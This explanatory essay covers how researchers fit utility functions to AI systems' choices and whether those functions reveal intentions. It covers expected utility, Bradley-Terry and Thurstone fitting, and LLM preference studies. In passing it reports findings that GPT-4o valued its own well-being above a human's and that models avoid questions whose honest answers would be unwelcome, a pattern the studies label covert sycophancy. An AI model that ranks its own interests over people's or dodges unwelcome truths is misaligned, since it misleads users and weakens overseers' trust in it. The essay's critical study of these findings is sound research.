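# Inferring what an AI system intends from its learned utility function

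## What a learned utility function is, and what people try to read from it

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Economists use utility functions to describe what people choose. AI researchers now also fit them to artificial systems by giving a system a series of options, recording its choices, and looking for numbers that rank each choice highest among the available options. Many people then use these numbers as a guide to what the system intends. On this reading, a social media feed that keeps putting outrage at the top wants its users angry, or at least hooked. Inferring an intention from a fitted function takes several steps, and any of them can fail even if the others hold.

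### Utility, belief, desire and intention

Most choices have uncertain results, so a ranking of outcomes does not by itself settle what to do. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, starts from a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Weight each payoff by its chance and add them up, and the bet is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3 on average. Expected utility theory keeps this arithmetic and changes what goes into it. Utilities replace money, because people care about other things too. The chooser's own degrees of belief replace the objective chances, which the chooser seldom knows. The expected utility of an act *a* is then

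EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*, *a*)

The sum runs over every possible state of the world *s*. Cr(*s*) is the probability the chooser assigns to that state, and U(*s*, *a*) is the utility of what happens if the chooser does *a* in that state.

Suppose the £4 is the bettor's bus fare home. Winning might then have a utility of 10 and losing a utility of −14, so the bet's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−14) = −2. If keeping the money and going home has a utility of 0, the bettor should decline, even though the bet makes money on average.

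Probabilities and utilities correspond to the everyday notions of belief and desire. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and desires as representations of a state to aim for, as a ranking of such states, or as an assignment of utilities to them. A researcher who observes a system from outside has to use a weaker notion of belief, which is the probability the system seems to assign to a state of the world, judging by its behavior or reports.

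The formula has no term for intention. An agent intends an outcome when it brings it about by an act chosen for that purpose, whether the outcome is the final end or a means to something else (the formal definitions differ in detail). A side effect is an outcome that the act causes but that was no part of the reason for choosing the act, whether or not it was foreseen. For example, a man who mows his lawn at seven on a Sunday morning may know that he will wake his neighbour. The lawn looks the same whatever his reason, but waking the neighbour is a side effect if he is mowing because the grass is long, and intended if he is mowing to get back at the neighbour for last week's party.

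### Three things called "learned"

People use the phrase "learned utility function" for at least two things. One is the acquired goal, which is whatever a system has come to pursue as a result of training, if it pursues anything. Another is the fitted utility, which an observer estimates from the system's choices and which may or may not correspond to anything in the system.

"Learned utility function" can also mean a system's own estimate of what its users like. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that many papers on recommender systems model the task as showing people the items they are most likely to engage with, and assume that people find those items most rewarding. Whether that assumption is sound depends on the evidence about clicks, but the resulting numbers are about the user either way. If a recommender system estimates a 10 per cent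 chance that Ann will click on a football story, that estimate is about Ann and doesn't show that the system itself values football.

All of these differ from the trained objective, the quantity that training rewarded. A system trained on clicks need not have clicks as its goal. A training procedure runs the system, scores the results, and adjusts the system's internal settings so that later results score higher. When the finished feed ranks tonight's stories, nobody has clicked on them yet, so those clicks cannot guide the ranking. Something already inside the system guides it, and training ensures only that this correlated with clicks well enough in the training data.

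If nearly all the stories people clicked on in those data had a question for a headline, a system that came to favour questions would score about as well as one that came to favour likely clicks, and the developer could not tell them apart from the scores. The difference would show once readers grew tired of question headlines, because only the system that favoured likely clicks would stop serving them. Humans are in a similar position with respect to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and people want sex, children and the good opinion of their relatives, but very few want copies of their genes as such, and most are content to use contraception.

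A system may also acquire no goal at all, just as a corkscrew is well shaped for opening bottles but pursues nothing. So the trained objective is a sensible first guess at the acquired goal, and for a simple system it may be a good one, but it is still a guess based on the system's training.

### From choices to intentions

Take a news feed that ranks items by predicted clicks. For each user and each item, a model estimates the chance that the user will click, and the feed shows the items in descending order of that estimate. People say very different things about systems like this:

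1. It acts as if it valued clicks.
2. It wants clicks.
3. It intends to change its users' tastes.
4. It intends its users harm.

A log of rankings could be enough to support the claim that the feed acts as if it valued clicks. That it wants clicks is a claim about what sort of system it is. To say that it intends to change tastes is to say that the change is part of why it ranks as it does, for instance because people with narrower tastes are easier to predict and so click more. If tastes drift merely because people come to like what they see a lot of, and the drift played no part in the ranking, then it is a side effect. The same goes for harm. A feed could make its users miserable, reliably and on a large scale, without the misery figuring anywhere in how it picks stories. (The list rises in what it accuses the feed of, and not by strict logic: a system could intend harm and leave everyone's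 tastes alone.)

Someone who begins with the log and ends with an accusation has followed a chain of inference:

choices → fitted utility → wants → intentions

Inferring a utility function from a system's choices is difficult because a finite set of choices may fit several functions equally well, and which functions fit depends on what we assume the system believes. Outside auditors meet this problem first, since they may have little more than the system's rankings.

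The second arrow goes from a description of choices to a claim about the chooser. Developers have the most practical reason to care about it, because they need to know what the feed will do after a redesign, during an election, or with a kind of story that was not in the log. If the feed really has a goal, its behaviour should still tend towards that goal in new conditions, whereas a summary that merely fits last year's rankings may not predict what the feed does next.

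The third arrow, from wants to intentions, remains difficult even for someone who knows the true utility function. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) gives the example of winning a million dollars, which has a high utility for nearly everyone. Most rational agents still do not intend to win it, because they know they can't. An intention therefore depends at least on both the utility and the perceived probability of success.

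The same work describes a more difficult case based on the doctrine of double effect, an ethical principle under which an agent may sometimes cause harm as a side effect but may not aim at it. Two systems with the same utility function and the same available actions are in the same situation. Each hits a dog, but only one complies with the doctrine. If that is possible, an observer who knows the utility function precisely still can't tell which system complied without information from elsewhere in the system.

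Regulators need this last step wherever their rules borrow the law's distinction between intended and accidental harm. As List points out, judges treat a premeditated crime quite differently from an accidental harm by a sleepwalker, even if the victim's injuries are identical. The distinction can matter to users too, because the remedy may depend on it, even though a person who loses two hours of sleep to a feed loses them whether or not the feed intended it. If the lost sleep is a side effect, a small change to the ranking could remove it, and the system would not resist the change. If the system aims to get late-night attention and is capable enough, it would still have a reason to find another way of getting it after one is blocked.

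### What "as if" means

The words "as if" in the mildest claim about the feed come out of a piece of mathematics. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that preferences among gambles can be written as a utility function exactly when they meet four conditions. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, and Bales both set the conditions out, in slightly different forms. In plain words they come to this:

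- Completeness: given any two gambles, the chooser prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a chooser who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, the chooser will give up B for a high enough chance of A with a small enough risk of C, and will hold on to B when the risk of C is large.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when some third gamble C is mixed into both sides in the same proportion.

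If the conditions hold, there is a utility function such that the chooser prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. Mathematicians call this kind of result a representation theorem. It shows how an observer can represent the choices but does not describe the process that produces them.

Bales distinguishes two claims that people often conflate. The first is that a system contains a probability function and a utility function, calculates the expected utility of each option, and chooses the option with the highest. The second is only that an observer can model the system as if it did this. A table that listed a choice for every situation would satisfy the second claim without doing any arithmetic, as long as its entries were consistent.

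Even consistency is easy to achieve. Bales describes an agent who starts with an apple, swaps it for a banana, swaps the banana for a carrot, and swaps the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. These trades seem to violate transitivity, and they leave the agent three pence poorer. But if the agent values a banana at time 1 above an apple at time 1, a carrot at time 2 above a banana at time 2, and an apple at time 3 above a carrot at time 3, its preferences are not circular and it is maximising utility. Any behaviour can be made to maximise utility by assigning positive utility to each thing the agent in fact does and zero to everything else.

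Any behaviour is consistent with the bare statement that a feed acts as if it maximised some utility function. Bales's remedy is to restrict the utilities in advance, on grounds with some independent support, such as knowledge of how the developers built the system or a presumption in favour of simple functions. The probabilities need limits too. The claim that the feed acts as if it valued clicks is informative because it specifies what the feed values. A log in which the feed kept passing over likely clicks for something else would count against it. Since all the content comes from the restriction, anyone who fits a utility function to a system should be able to say what the restriction was and why others should accept it.

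### Two views of desire

Whether the feed wants clicks depends partly on what wanting is, and philosophers of mind disagree about that. Daniel Dennett proposed taking the "intentional stance", which means treating a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and seeing how well that predicts its behavior. By Dennett's definition, which List quotes, a system that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an intentional system, and there is no deeper fact to find. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, class both Dennett and Donald Davidson as interpretationists. The view suits anyone who fits utilities to a system's behavior, because an interpreter can in principle identify its beliefs and desires without examining its internals.

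The usual worry about interpretationism is that it attributes beliefs and desires too freely, since one can "interpret" a thermometer as believing that it is warm. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, interpretationists like Dennett reply that talk of beliefs and desires has to explain the thing better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact would. Someone who knows that the feed sorts stories by a click estimate, and who can read the estimates, can already predict every ranking. Adding that the feed wants clicks improves none of those predictions, so the simple feed looks like a doubtful case by Dennett's standard. A system that found new ways to raise clicks each time its engineers blocked an old one would be a much better candidate.

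According to the rival view, representationalism, a desire is a state inside the system that has content and helps cause the system's behaviour. Jerry Fodor required such states to have meanings that can be evaluated (as a belief can be true or false), to have causal powers, and to largely obey the generalisations of everyday psychology. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite a 2011 estimate by Eric Schwitzgebel that most philosophers of mind probably accept some such view about belief. For a representationalist, a utility function that fits a system's behaviour perfectly can still be wrong about its desires, because two systems might behave alike while only one contains the relevant state.

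Sometimes the two views agree. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a simulated town, built by Park and colleagues in 2023, in which each resident consists of a language model and text files. One resident's file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program fed that goal into the resident's daily planning, and the resident invited everyone in town and asked what they would like to do at the party. An interpretationist can attribute the goal to the resident because little else connects those conversations, and a representationalist can do so because the goal is written in the file.

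The feed contains no such sentence. Its click estimates are representations with causal powers, but they are about what users will do, so they look like beliefs. A sorting rule puts likely clicks at the top of the page, and it isn't obvious that such a rule is the sort of state Fodor had in mind.

List takes a position between these two, and it is probably the most useful one for people who fit utility functions. He holds that a system's capacities are real and that the success of explanations in terms of beliefs and desires is evidence of them, much as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists. A good fit is therefore some evidence of these capacities, but not proof, and failures are evidence against them. A chatbot that gives different answers to different users, or to the same question in other words, is a poor candidate for having stable inner states.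 On List's account, a mental state is the difference-making cause of an act if the agent would not have performed the act without that state and would still have performed it with that state in other similar circumstances. An experimenter can try to check this in an AI system by changing the state and observing what the system does.

He also argues, in reply to critics who say that it is all just an algorithm, that a low-level description of a system can be correct and still leave room for a higher-level one. People are made of cells, for example, but nobody thinks a complete description of the cells would show that voters have no reasons for their votes.

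### Whose intention it is

Even if the feed does intend something, the intention might really belong to the people who built it. Hibbard discusses this while answering the complaint that an ethics of utilities ignores the intentions behind acts. He replies that we know other people's intentions only from their behaviour, including speech, and that a utility function defined over an agent's whole history of interactions can express an intention as well as anything else can. If utility-maximising machines have intentions, he argues, they simply intend to maximise the function that humans designed for them. If they cannot have intentions, the intention behind their acts belongs to the humans who made them and designed the function. Hibbard concludes that the makers must take ethical responsibility in either case.

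He may well be right about responsibility. The dilemma is less helpful for working out what a trained system intends, because its first branch assumes that humans designed the function the machine maximises. When a system acquires its goal through training, the designers chose the training objective, and the acquired goal may differ from it. Even a designed function does not guarantee that the machine serves its designers' purposes. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reports an argument by Dewey that machines with human-designed utility functions will alter their surroundings to maximise the function without accomplishing what the designers intended.

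Hibbard's book gives an example of how that could happen. The head of an imaginary company called Omniscience can't follow what the company's AI has worked out about its customers, so he tells it to maximise profits. A human manager given the same instruction would mostly balance it against norms such as not stealing. The AI would commit harmful acts whenever it could avoid legal consequences that lower profits, though the head of the company never intended those acts. On the first branch of the dilemma, it is true that the AI intends to maximise profits, but this doesn't settle whether the harm to any given customer was a means to profit or a side effect of pursuing it.

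## Fitting a utility function to a system's choices

Fitting a utility function means turning a set of separate choices into one number per outcome. Louis Thurstone published a method for doing this with human judgements in 1927, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published another in 1952. AI researchers use both methods almost unchanged. They mostly apply them to language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they can present any choice to these models in words.

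### From choices to numbers

Elicitation means giving a system a set of choices in order to fit a utility function to its answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) started with 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B".

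Language models answer with some randomness, so the team usually repeated each prompt ten times. They also swapped the two descriptions and asked again, because some models favour a position or letter regardless of the description attached to it. Across both orders, a model that always answers "A" picks each description half the time. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and asking about all of them would take a lot of computation. A program therefore began with a random selection of pairs, fitted provisional utilities, and then asked about pairs whose utilities looked close and whose outcomes had seldom come up.

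The next step is to find the numbers that best match the answers. The Bradley–Terry model gives each outcome a utility *u* and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*u*(A) − *u*(B))))

When A and B have equal utility, the probability that the system chooses A is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's utility rises further above B's. Solving the formula for the difference in utility gives the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the number of times the system chose A divided by the number of times it chose B.

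Suppose A beats B in 80 of 100 choices, and B beats C in 73 of 100. The odds of A over B are 80 to 20, or 4, so the utility gap between them is the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.39. The odds of B over C are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, which gives a gap of 0.99. Utilities lie on a single line, so the gap between A and C must be 1.39 + 0.99 = 2.38. The formula then predicts that A will beat C about 91 or 92 times in 100, although nobody has yet compared them. Adding 50 to all three utilities would not change any prediction, because only the gaps matter.

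Thurstone's model, which Mazeika and colleagues used, treats the utility of an outcome as something that wobbles from one occasion to the next. Each utility follows a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ², and the outcome with the higher value on the day wins:

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)))

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. With equal variances, Thurstone's model predicts that A beats C about 93 times in the same example, so the two models barely differ. Thurstone's model also allows one outcome to have a larger variance than another, which is useful if a system's choices are consistent about money but erratic about, say, elections.

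Both models estimate the utility gap between two options from how inconsistently the system chooses between them. If it picks A over B all 100 times, the best-fitting gap is infinite. A news feed that sorts stories by a fixed score behaves like this, and its log records the order of the stories but not how far apart their scores are. Analysts usually add a penalty on large values to keep the estimates finite, and when the choices are lopsided, the estimated gap depends partly on that penalty.

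Swapping the options is one way to deal with a habit of picking the first. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) randomised the order and added a term α to the Bradley–Terry gap, positive for a model that favours the first option and negative for one that favours the second. They report results in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, in which a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The gap of 1.39 above is 241 points. On a set of occupational tasks, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had an α of 964 points, so if offered two tasks with equal utilities, it would pick the first with odds of about 257 to 1.

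Correction cannot always make a fitted utility function usable. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose a hotel room for a traveller from each of 240 pairs. They fitted the same kind of formula, with each room's utility as a weighted sum of its view, floor, price and other features. Comparing the weight on a harbour view with the weight on price gives the amount a model would pay for the view. Several small models picked the first room regardless of its features, and some fits implied that a higher price made a room more attractive. The researchers excluded those models, although the software had produced weights for them.

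### How well one set of numbers fits

To test a fit, an analyst sets some pairs aside, fits the utilities to the rest, and compares the predictions with the system's choices. In the example, the analyst would set aside the pair A and C and predict 91 or 92 wins for A.

Suppose A wins only 60 of 100 comparisons with C. The order still holds, since A beats C more often than not, but the distances between the utilities no longer fit the results. Even allowing for chance in the first two results, the predicted number of wins should lie between roughly 85 and 95. Unequal variances don't explain the gap either, because as long as the utilities vary independently, Thurstone's model cannot put A's wins over C below 73. Some consideration must affect the choice between A and C that doesn't affect the other two choices. For instance, if A and C are reports of the same football match and B is a recipe,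 the system may compare the reports on grounds that don't come up when it compares either one with the recipe. An analyst who fitted Bradley–Terry to all three pairs anyway would get predictions of about 66, 59 and 74 wins where the system gave 80, 73 and 60, an error of about 14 for each pair.

All three of those predictions still have the right winner. Mazeika and colleagues converted the model's choice frequencies for each held-out pair into a single winner before comparing, so a fit can score perfectly on their test and still be badly wrong about how strongly a system prefers one thing to another.

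A more basic failure is a cycle, in which a system picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No set of numbers can reproduce those choices. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in, on average, one of every four sets of three options. Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, and found that cycles became rarer as models scored higher on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. In the largest models the rate was below 1 per cent. Held-out accuracy also rose with scale. Larger models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the average utility of the gambles' possible results, as the expected utility formula requires.

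Wang and colleagues found the same tendency in 20 newer models choosing which of two questions to answer. The correlation between a model's cycle rate and its score on a general capability index was −0.67. Part of this correlation came from models' habit of favoring an option because of its position, which produces cycles and is more common in weak models. With the six most affected models removed, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation weakened to −0.43, which chance could explain. On the occupational tasks, the correlation after the same filter was −0.25, which chance could also explain.

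The two teams disagree about how to interpret a model's habit of choosing an option by its position. Wang and colleagues regard a cycle caused by this habit as incoherent, like any other cycle. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model always answers "A" to show indifference when the prompt forbids a tie, and they note that averaging over both orders made their utilities predict held-out choices better. That improvement supports treating these pairs as ties when fitting utilities. It is weaker evidence that the habit expresses indifference, since a bias that decided only close calls would produce the same improvement.

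Low cycle rates also depend on which outcomes are compared. If most comparisons are as easy as a kayak against an asteroid strike, a system's preferences will seldom form a cycle. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, made the comparisons harder. They turned statements from the 2025 list into ladders of seven versions, ordered from worst to best, that differ in one respect, such as the depth of a recession. They kept 100 ladders after checks by people and by another model. They then had each version compared with 30 fixed statements from outside its ladder, 20 times each. If a model prefers a mild recession to a deep one, it should choose the mild one over any given outside statement at least as often as it chooses the deep one.

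When the models chose directly between two rungs, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. When they compared the rungs with the outside statements, only 59.5 per cent of the seven-point curves rose or stayed level at every step. The averages for individual models and settings ranged from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent, and the lowest was for a model that had not been trained as an assistant. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent the models are.

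The measure penalises small dips but lets flat curves pass. A drop from 50 to 48 per cent fails a whole curve, even though it need not involve a cycle, and smooth rising curves fitted the same data closely (an average R² of 0.93, where 1 is perfect). A model that rejected every rung in favour of the outside statement would score 100 per cent, because its curve would be flat. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with step-by-step reasoning switched on scored highest, and its curves were notably flat. A separate test found a reliable trend in only 58 per cent of them, the lowest share of all the models and settings. Opus 4.6 had also written the ladders, which may have helped its score.

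The same problem affects the finding about reasoning. Letting the smallest of three GPT-5.4 models reason before answering raised its score from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent, above the largest model's 41.3 per cent without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues infer that reasoning improves coherence more than size does. But the share of the small model's curves with a reliable trend fell from 86.1 to 76.8 per cent, so some of the gain may have come from flatter curves. The evidence against a simple effect of size is stronger, because the middle model outscored the largest both with and without reasoning.

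### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known results in *Utility Engineering* are about what one life is worth in terms of another. Mazeika and colleagues wrote outcomes of the form "*N* units of *X*", where *X* might be lives saved in a given country, fitted utilities to them as before, and drew a curve through the results for each *X*:

U(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

Because the curves are logarithmic, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. An exchange rate is the pair of quantities at which two curves give the same utility. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued about ten American lives as much as one Japanese life. By the same method, it valued about ten Christian lives as much as one atheist's, and its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny favouring any country when asked directly.

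A small difference in utility can turn into a large exchange rate. If two curves have the same slope *a* and their intercepts differ by *d*, the rate is exp(*d*/*a*). With *d* = 0.5, a slope of 0.5 gives a rate of 2.7 to 1, and a slope of 0.2 gives 12 to 1. A shallow slope means the model's choices hardly respond to the number of lives, so a large rate may come from a strong bias between countries or from a mild bias combined with a shallow slope. Publishing the slopes would show which. The rates also don't show the model's beliefs about the people saved, such as their age.

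Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense" and that the values of larger models converge, probably because the models learn from much the same text. They argue that developers should reshape the models' utilities directly. They add that their results do not show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts an outcome's fitted utility from the model's internal activity while it reads the description. In larger models, the probe's utilities predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted to those choices. This is relevant to representationalists, but a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model's choices depend on it.

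### Whether the numbers belong to the model or to the prompt

Fitted utilities can show what GPT-4o values, rather than how it answered one prompt, only if they stay similar when the prompt changes. Mazeika and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, reworded the request, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and placed the question inside long records of software repairs. Each model's utilities stayed closely correlated across these changes.

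None of these changes gives a model a reason to choose differently. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) tested changes that might. Five models faced the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also with no task. They could reason for a few hundred words before answering. In each of these five settings, each model compared every pair of 50 outcomes ten times in each order, for a total of 122,500 choices per model.

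The rankings of the 50 outcomes were broadly similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between pairs of contexts. Although 60.8 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair, this percentage overstates the instability, because each outcome could move in any of ten pairs and the average shift was 2.5 places out of 50. Rankings changed more among the outcomes of greatest moral interest, those about human lives in different regions, where the correlation between the two most dissimilar contexts averaged 0.71. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other contexts.

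Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates vary by a factor of 2.47 between contexts for the median pair of outcomes. They calculate an exchange rate by setting the utility of "no change" at zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's, whereas the ten-to-one figure in the 2025 work compares quantities of lives. For each pair, they then divide the largest of five estimates by the smallest, a ratio that would exceed 1 through noise alone. The typical shift between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. Their five models also did not include GPT-4o. The shuffled rankings of human lives are therefore better evidence against a fixed value for a life than the 2.47 is.

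Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether context changes the model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expects. A defender of the 2025 results could argue that it changes only the guess, and that a model writing a Reddit post picks whatever suits the post, much as a novelist can write a villain without becoming one. But if guesses about the user affect the answers, they can also do so in the bare prompt, where the model still has to work out what sort of reply a stranger wants. Its reasoning there was formal and hedged, rather like the school essay.

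Users also need some sensitivity to context. In the hotel experiments by Reusens and colleagues, models paid more for comfort when the traveller was on a company's account or had picked expensive rooms before, and less for a student on a budget. An assistant that put the same price on a harbour view for everyone would serve some of these travellers badly. A utility function can allow for this if the outcomes include the circumstances, so that "a view for a student" and "a view for an executive" get separate utilities. But then a utility function fitted to one set of circumstances no longer predicts choices in another.

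The evidence so far supports a coarse ranking, in which a model prefers a cure to a cash gift and a cash gift to a debt in almost any setting. It does not yet show that fine rankings within a subject, or exchange rates between lives, are fixed properties of a model.

### Choices the system has to carry out

In the experiments with kayaks and asteroids, nobody receives a kayak. These are stated preferences, choices between described outcomes with no consequence for the chooser. Economists distrust them in people, who often say one thing and do another. A revealed preference comes from choices that the chooser has to carry out or live with, and Wang and colleagues designed three experiments to obtain them. Each of the 20 models named its choice on the first line and then had to do what it had chosen:

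- In the first experiment, a model chose between a shorter list of tasks and one twice as long. Three kinds of task were mechanical (converting temperatures, sorting words, writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors, joke meanings for acronyms).
- In the second, it chose which of two questions to answer. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from the website Quora and 20 were synthetic.
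- In the third, it chose between tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of work from 44 occupations. To save money the researchers cut the work off after 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but the models didn't know this when they chose.

Most models took the shorter list more readily when the work was mechanical than when it was creative, even when the outputs were the same length. Nearly every model preferred synthetic questions to other kinds, often by hundreds of Elo points, and all 20 ranked requests for recommendations and ethical judgements low. The gap between a model's most and least preferred categories was typically over 600 points, which means it would choose the former about 97 times in 100. Among work tasks, the models preferred those in professional, scientific and technical services to those in real estate.

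Wang and colleagues then had the models label a larger set of questions on 15 features and estimated each feature's effect with the others held constant. The last column below converts each effect into how often a question with the feature would be chosen over an otherwise equal question without it.

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Share of choices won |
|---|---|---|
| A very helpful answer is possible | +204 | 76% |
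| The answer could do harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Obscene wording | −463 | 6–7% |

In this design, a model that chooses to write crossword clues then writes them, so its choice at least matches what it does next. The comparison with human experiments is weaker. Economists take a person's choice of the longer list seriously because the person must spend an afternoon on it. Wang and colleagues say that the models' choices have real consequences for the models, but they concede that output length is only a proxy for effort and take no position on whether models experience anything. If the work is no burden to a model, a revealed choice is still good evidence of what the model will do, but it is no better than a stated choice as evidence of what the model cares about.

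### What the names claim

Wang and colleagues call their main findings tedium aversion, "leisure"-seeking and covert sycophancy. They define each by behaviour and say they use "preference" descriptively. The names still suggest that a system is motivated by boredom, a wish for time off or a wish to please, but in each case another explanation fits the same choices.

To create questions about leisure, the researchers asked models to write about anything they wanted. The essays were mostly contemplative, on subjects such as memory, attention and silence. A language model then wrote questions that might have prompted such essays. Models preferred these questions, whose answers resemble what they write when a prompt leaves the subject open. They may have a taste for reflection, but it is equally possible that they favour whatever kind of text they produce most readily, which would not require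 any wish for rest. The leisure questions were also the only synthetic ones among the 200, which may have affected the result, although the researchers made them imitate the casual style of real users. Synthetic questions based on the models' answers to troubleshooting requests would have made a useful control.

Only the mechanical tasks had right and wrong answers. A model trained to be accurate has more chances to make a mistake in a list of 160 temperatures than in one of 80, but a longer list of metaphors doesn't add this risk. A model avoiding errors would therefore show the same pattern as one avoiding tedium. Telling the two apart would require dull tasks with no wrong answers, such as typing out filler text, or inventive tasks whose answers can be marked right or wrong.

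"Covert sycophancy" is the strongest claim. Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear. The discussion in *AI Revealed Preferences* attributes it to training on human approval, and suggests that it may since have become hidden, so that models now avoid unwelcome answers instead of flattering their users. The researchers observed that models pass over questions that the models themselves label as likely to have an unwelcome honest answer. Holding the other labelled features constant rules out some rival explanations, such as danger or obscenity, but it can't rule out features that nobody labelled, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. For example, questions with unwelcome answers may be harder to answer well in a few paragraphs. The labels are also a little uncertain. The models made them under the heading "honesty tension", which the researchers later renamed "uncomfortable truth",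 and across all 15 features the models' agreement was moderate (0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

If a motive to please explains the avoidance, the model should avoid a question when the honest answer is unwelcome but not when the answer to the same question is welcome. A researcher could test this by asking "Is this any good?" about a good business plan and a bad one, keeping everything else the same. If the model avoided the question only for the bad plan, the case for sycophancy would be much stronger. Until someone runs this test, "avoids questions with unwelcome answers" describes the finding just as well as "sycophancy" does, without assuming a motive.

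### What a report of a fitted utility should state

Readers can judge a fitted utility only if its authors tell them how they got it. At a minimum a report should give:

- the version of the model, its randomness setting, and whether it reasoned before answering;
- the full list of outcomes and which pairs the model compared (Wang and colleagues compared each question with only nine of the other 199, so scores from different groups of questions are comparable only through the penalty in the fit);
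- the exact prompt, including any task around it, and whether the model had to carry out its choice;
- the treatment of position habits, refusals and discarded cases;
- the formula, any penalty or assumed curve, and the outcome set at zero, if there is one;
- the errors on held-out pairs in predicted percentages as well as in winners, and the rate of cycles beside the 25 per cent that coin-tossing would give;
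- a plain description of each finding, separate from any name that implies a motive.

By these standards, the claim that GPT-4o values one Japanese life as much as ten American ones would need rewriting. In early 2025, the model was given descriptions of two states of the world and answered with a single letter to show which it would prefer. The question was not part of a task, and nothing depended on the answer. Logarithmic curves fitted to those answers had the same value at about ten American lives as at one Japanese life.

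## Why different utility functions can explain the same behaviour

A fitted utility function that predicts every choice in the data may be only one of many that do. Some of the others differ from it only in scale and zero point, as Fahrenheit differs from Celsius. Others would support quite different accusations about what the system intends. More data of the same kind won't rule these out, and even an analyst who knew exactly what the system does in every situation would still face the problem.

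### Rescaling

The bettor who needed his bus fare gave winning a utility of 10, losing −14 and going home 0. The bet was worth −2, so he went home. Multiplying all three utilities by 3 and adding 5 gives 35, −37 and 5. The bet is now worth −1 and going home is worth 5, so he still goes home. Multiplying any utility function by a positive number and adding any constant leaves every choice between gambles unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) cites von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that no other change to the utilities preserves all of these choices.

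So a negative utility does not mean that a system dislikes an outcome, and a utility of 35 in one system does not mean a stronger preference than a utility of 10 in another. The ratios between utility gaps, however, are the same in both versions. The gap between going home and winning is five-sevenths of the gap between losing and going home.

Noisy choices do not fix the unit, because the Bradley–Terry formula assumes a particular level of noise when it turns 80 wins in 100 into a gap of 1.39. If the analyst multiplies the gap by a sensitivity β, a gap of 1.39 with β = 1 predicts the same 80 wins as a gap of 13.9 with β = 0.1. The wins alone therefore cannot distinguish a system with strong preferences and low sensitivity from one with weak preferences and high sensitivity. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, makes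 the general point that a rescaled reward with a matching noise scale fits the same observations.

Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change a system's choices when each utility is assigned to a whole outcome. It can change them when the system scores points at every step and decides when to stop. For example, a system that loses one point for each step in a maze has a reason to find the exit quickly. If 2 is added to the score for every step, the system gains a point per step instead, so it has a reason to stay in the maze forever.

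### Moving a reward to another step

At each step in a series of choices, the system is in a state *s*, takes an action *a*, and arrives in a new state *s*′. A reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) assigns a number to that step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so the utility of a history is the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected utility. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer the reward function from a policy.

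Now choose any function Φ that gives a number to each state (0 if the process ends there), and add this to the reward for every step:

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

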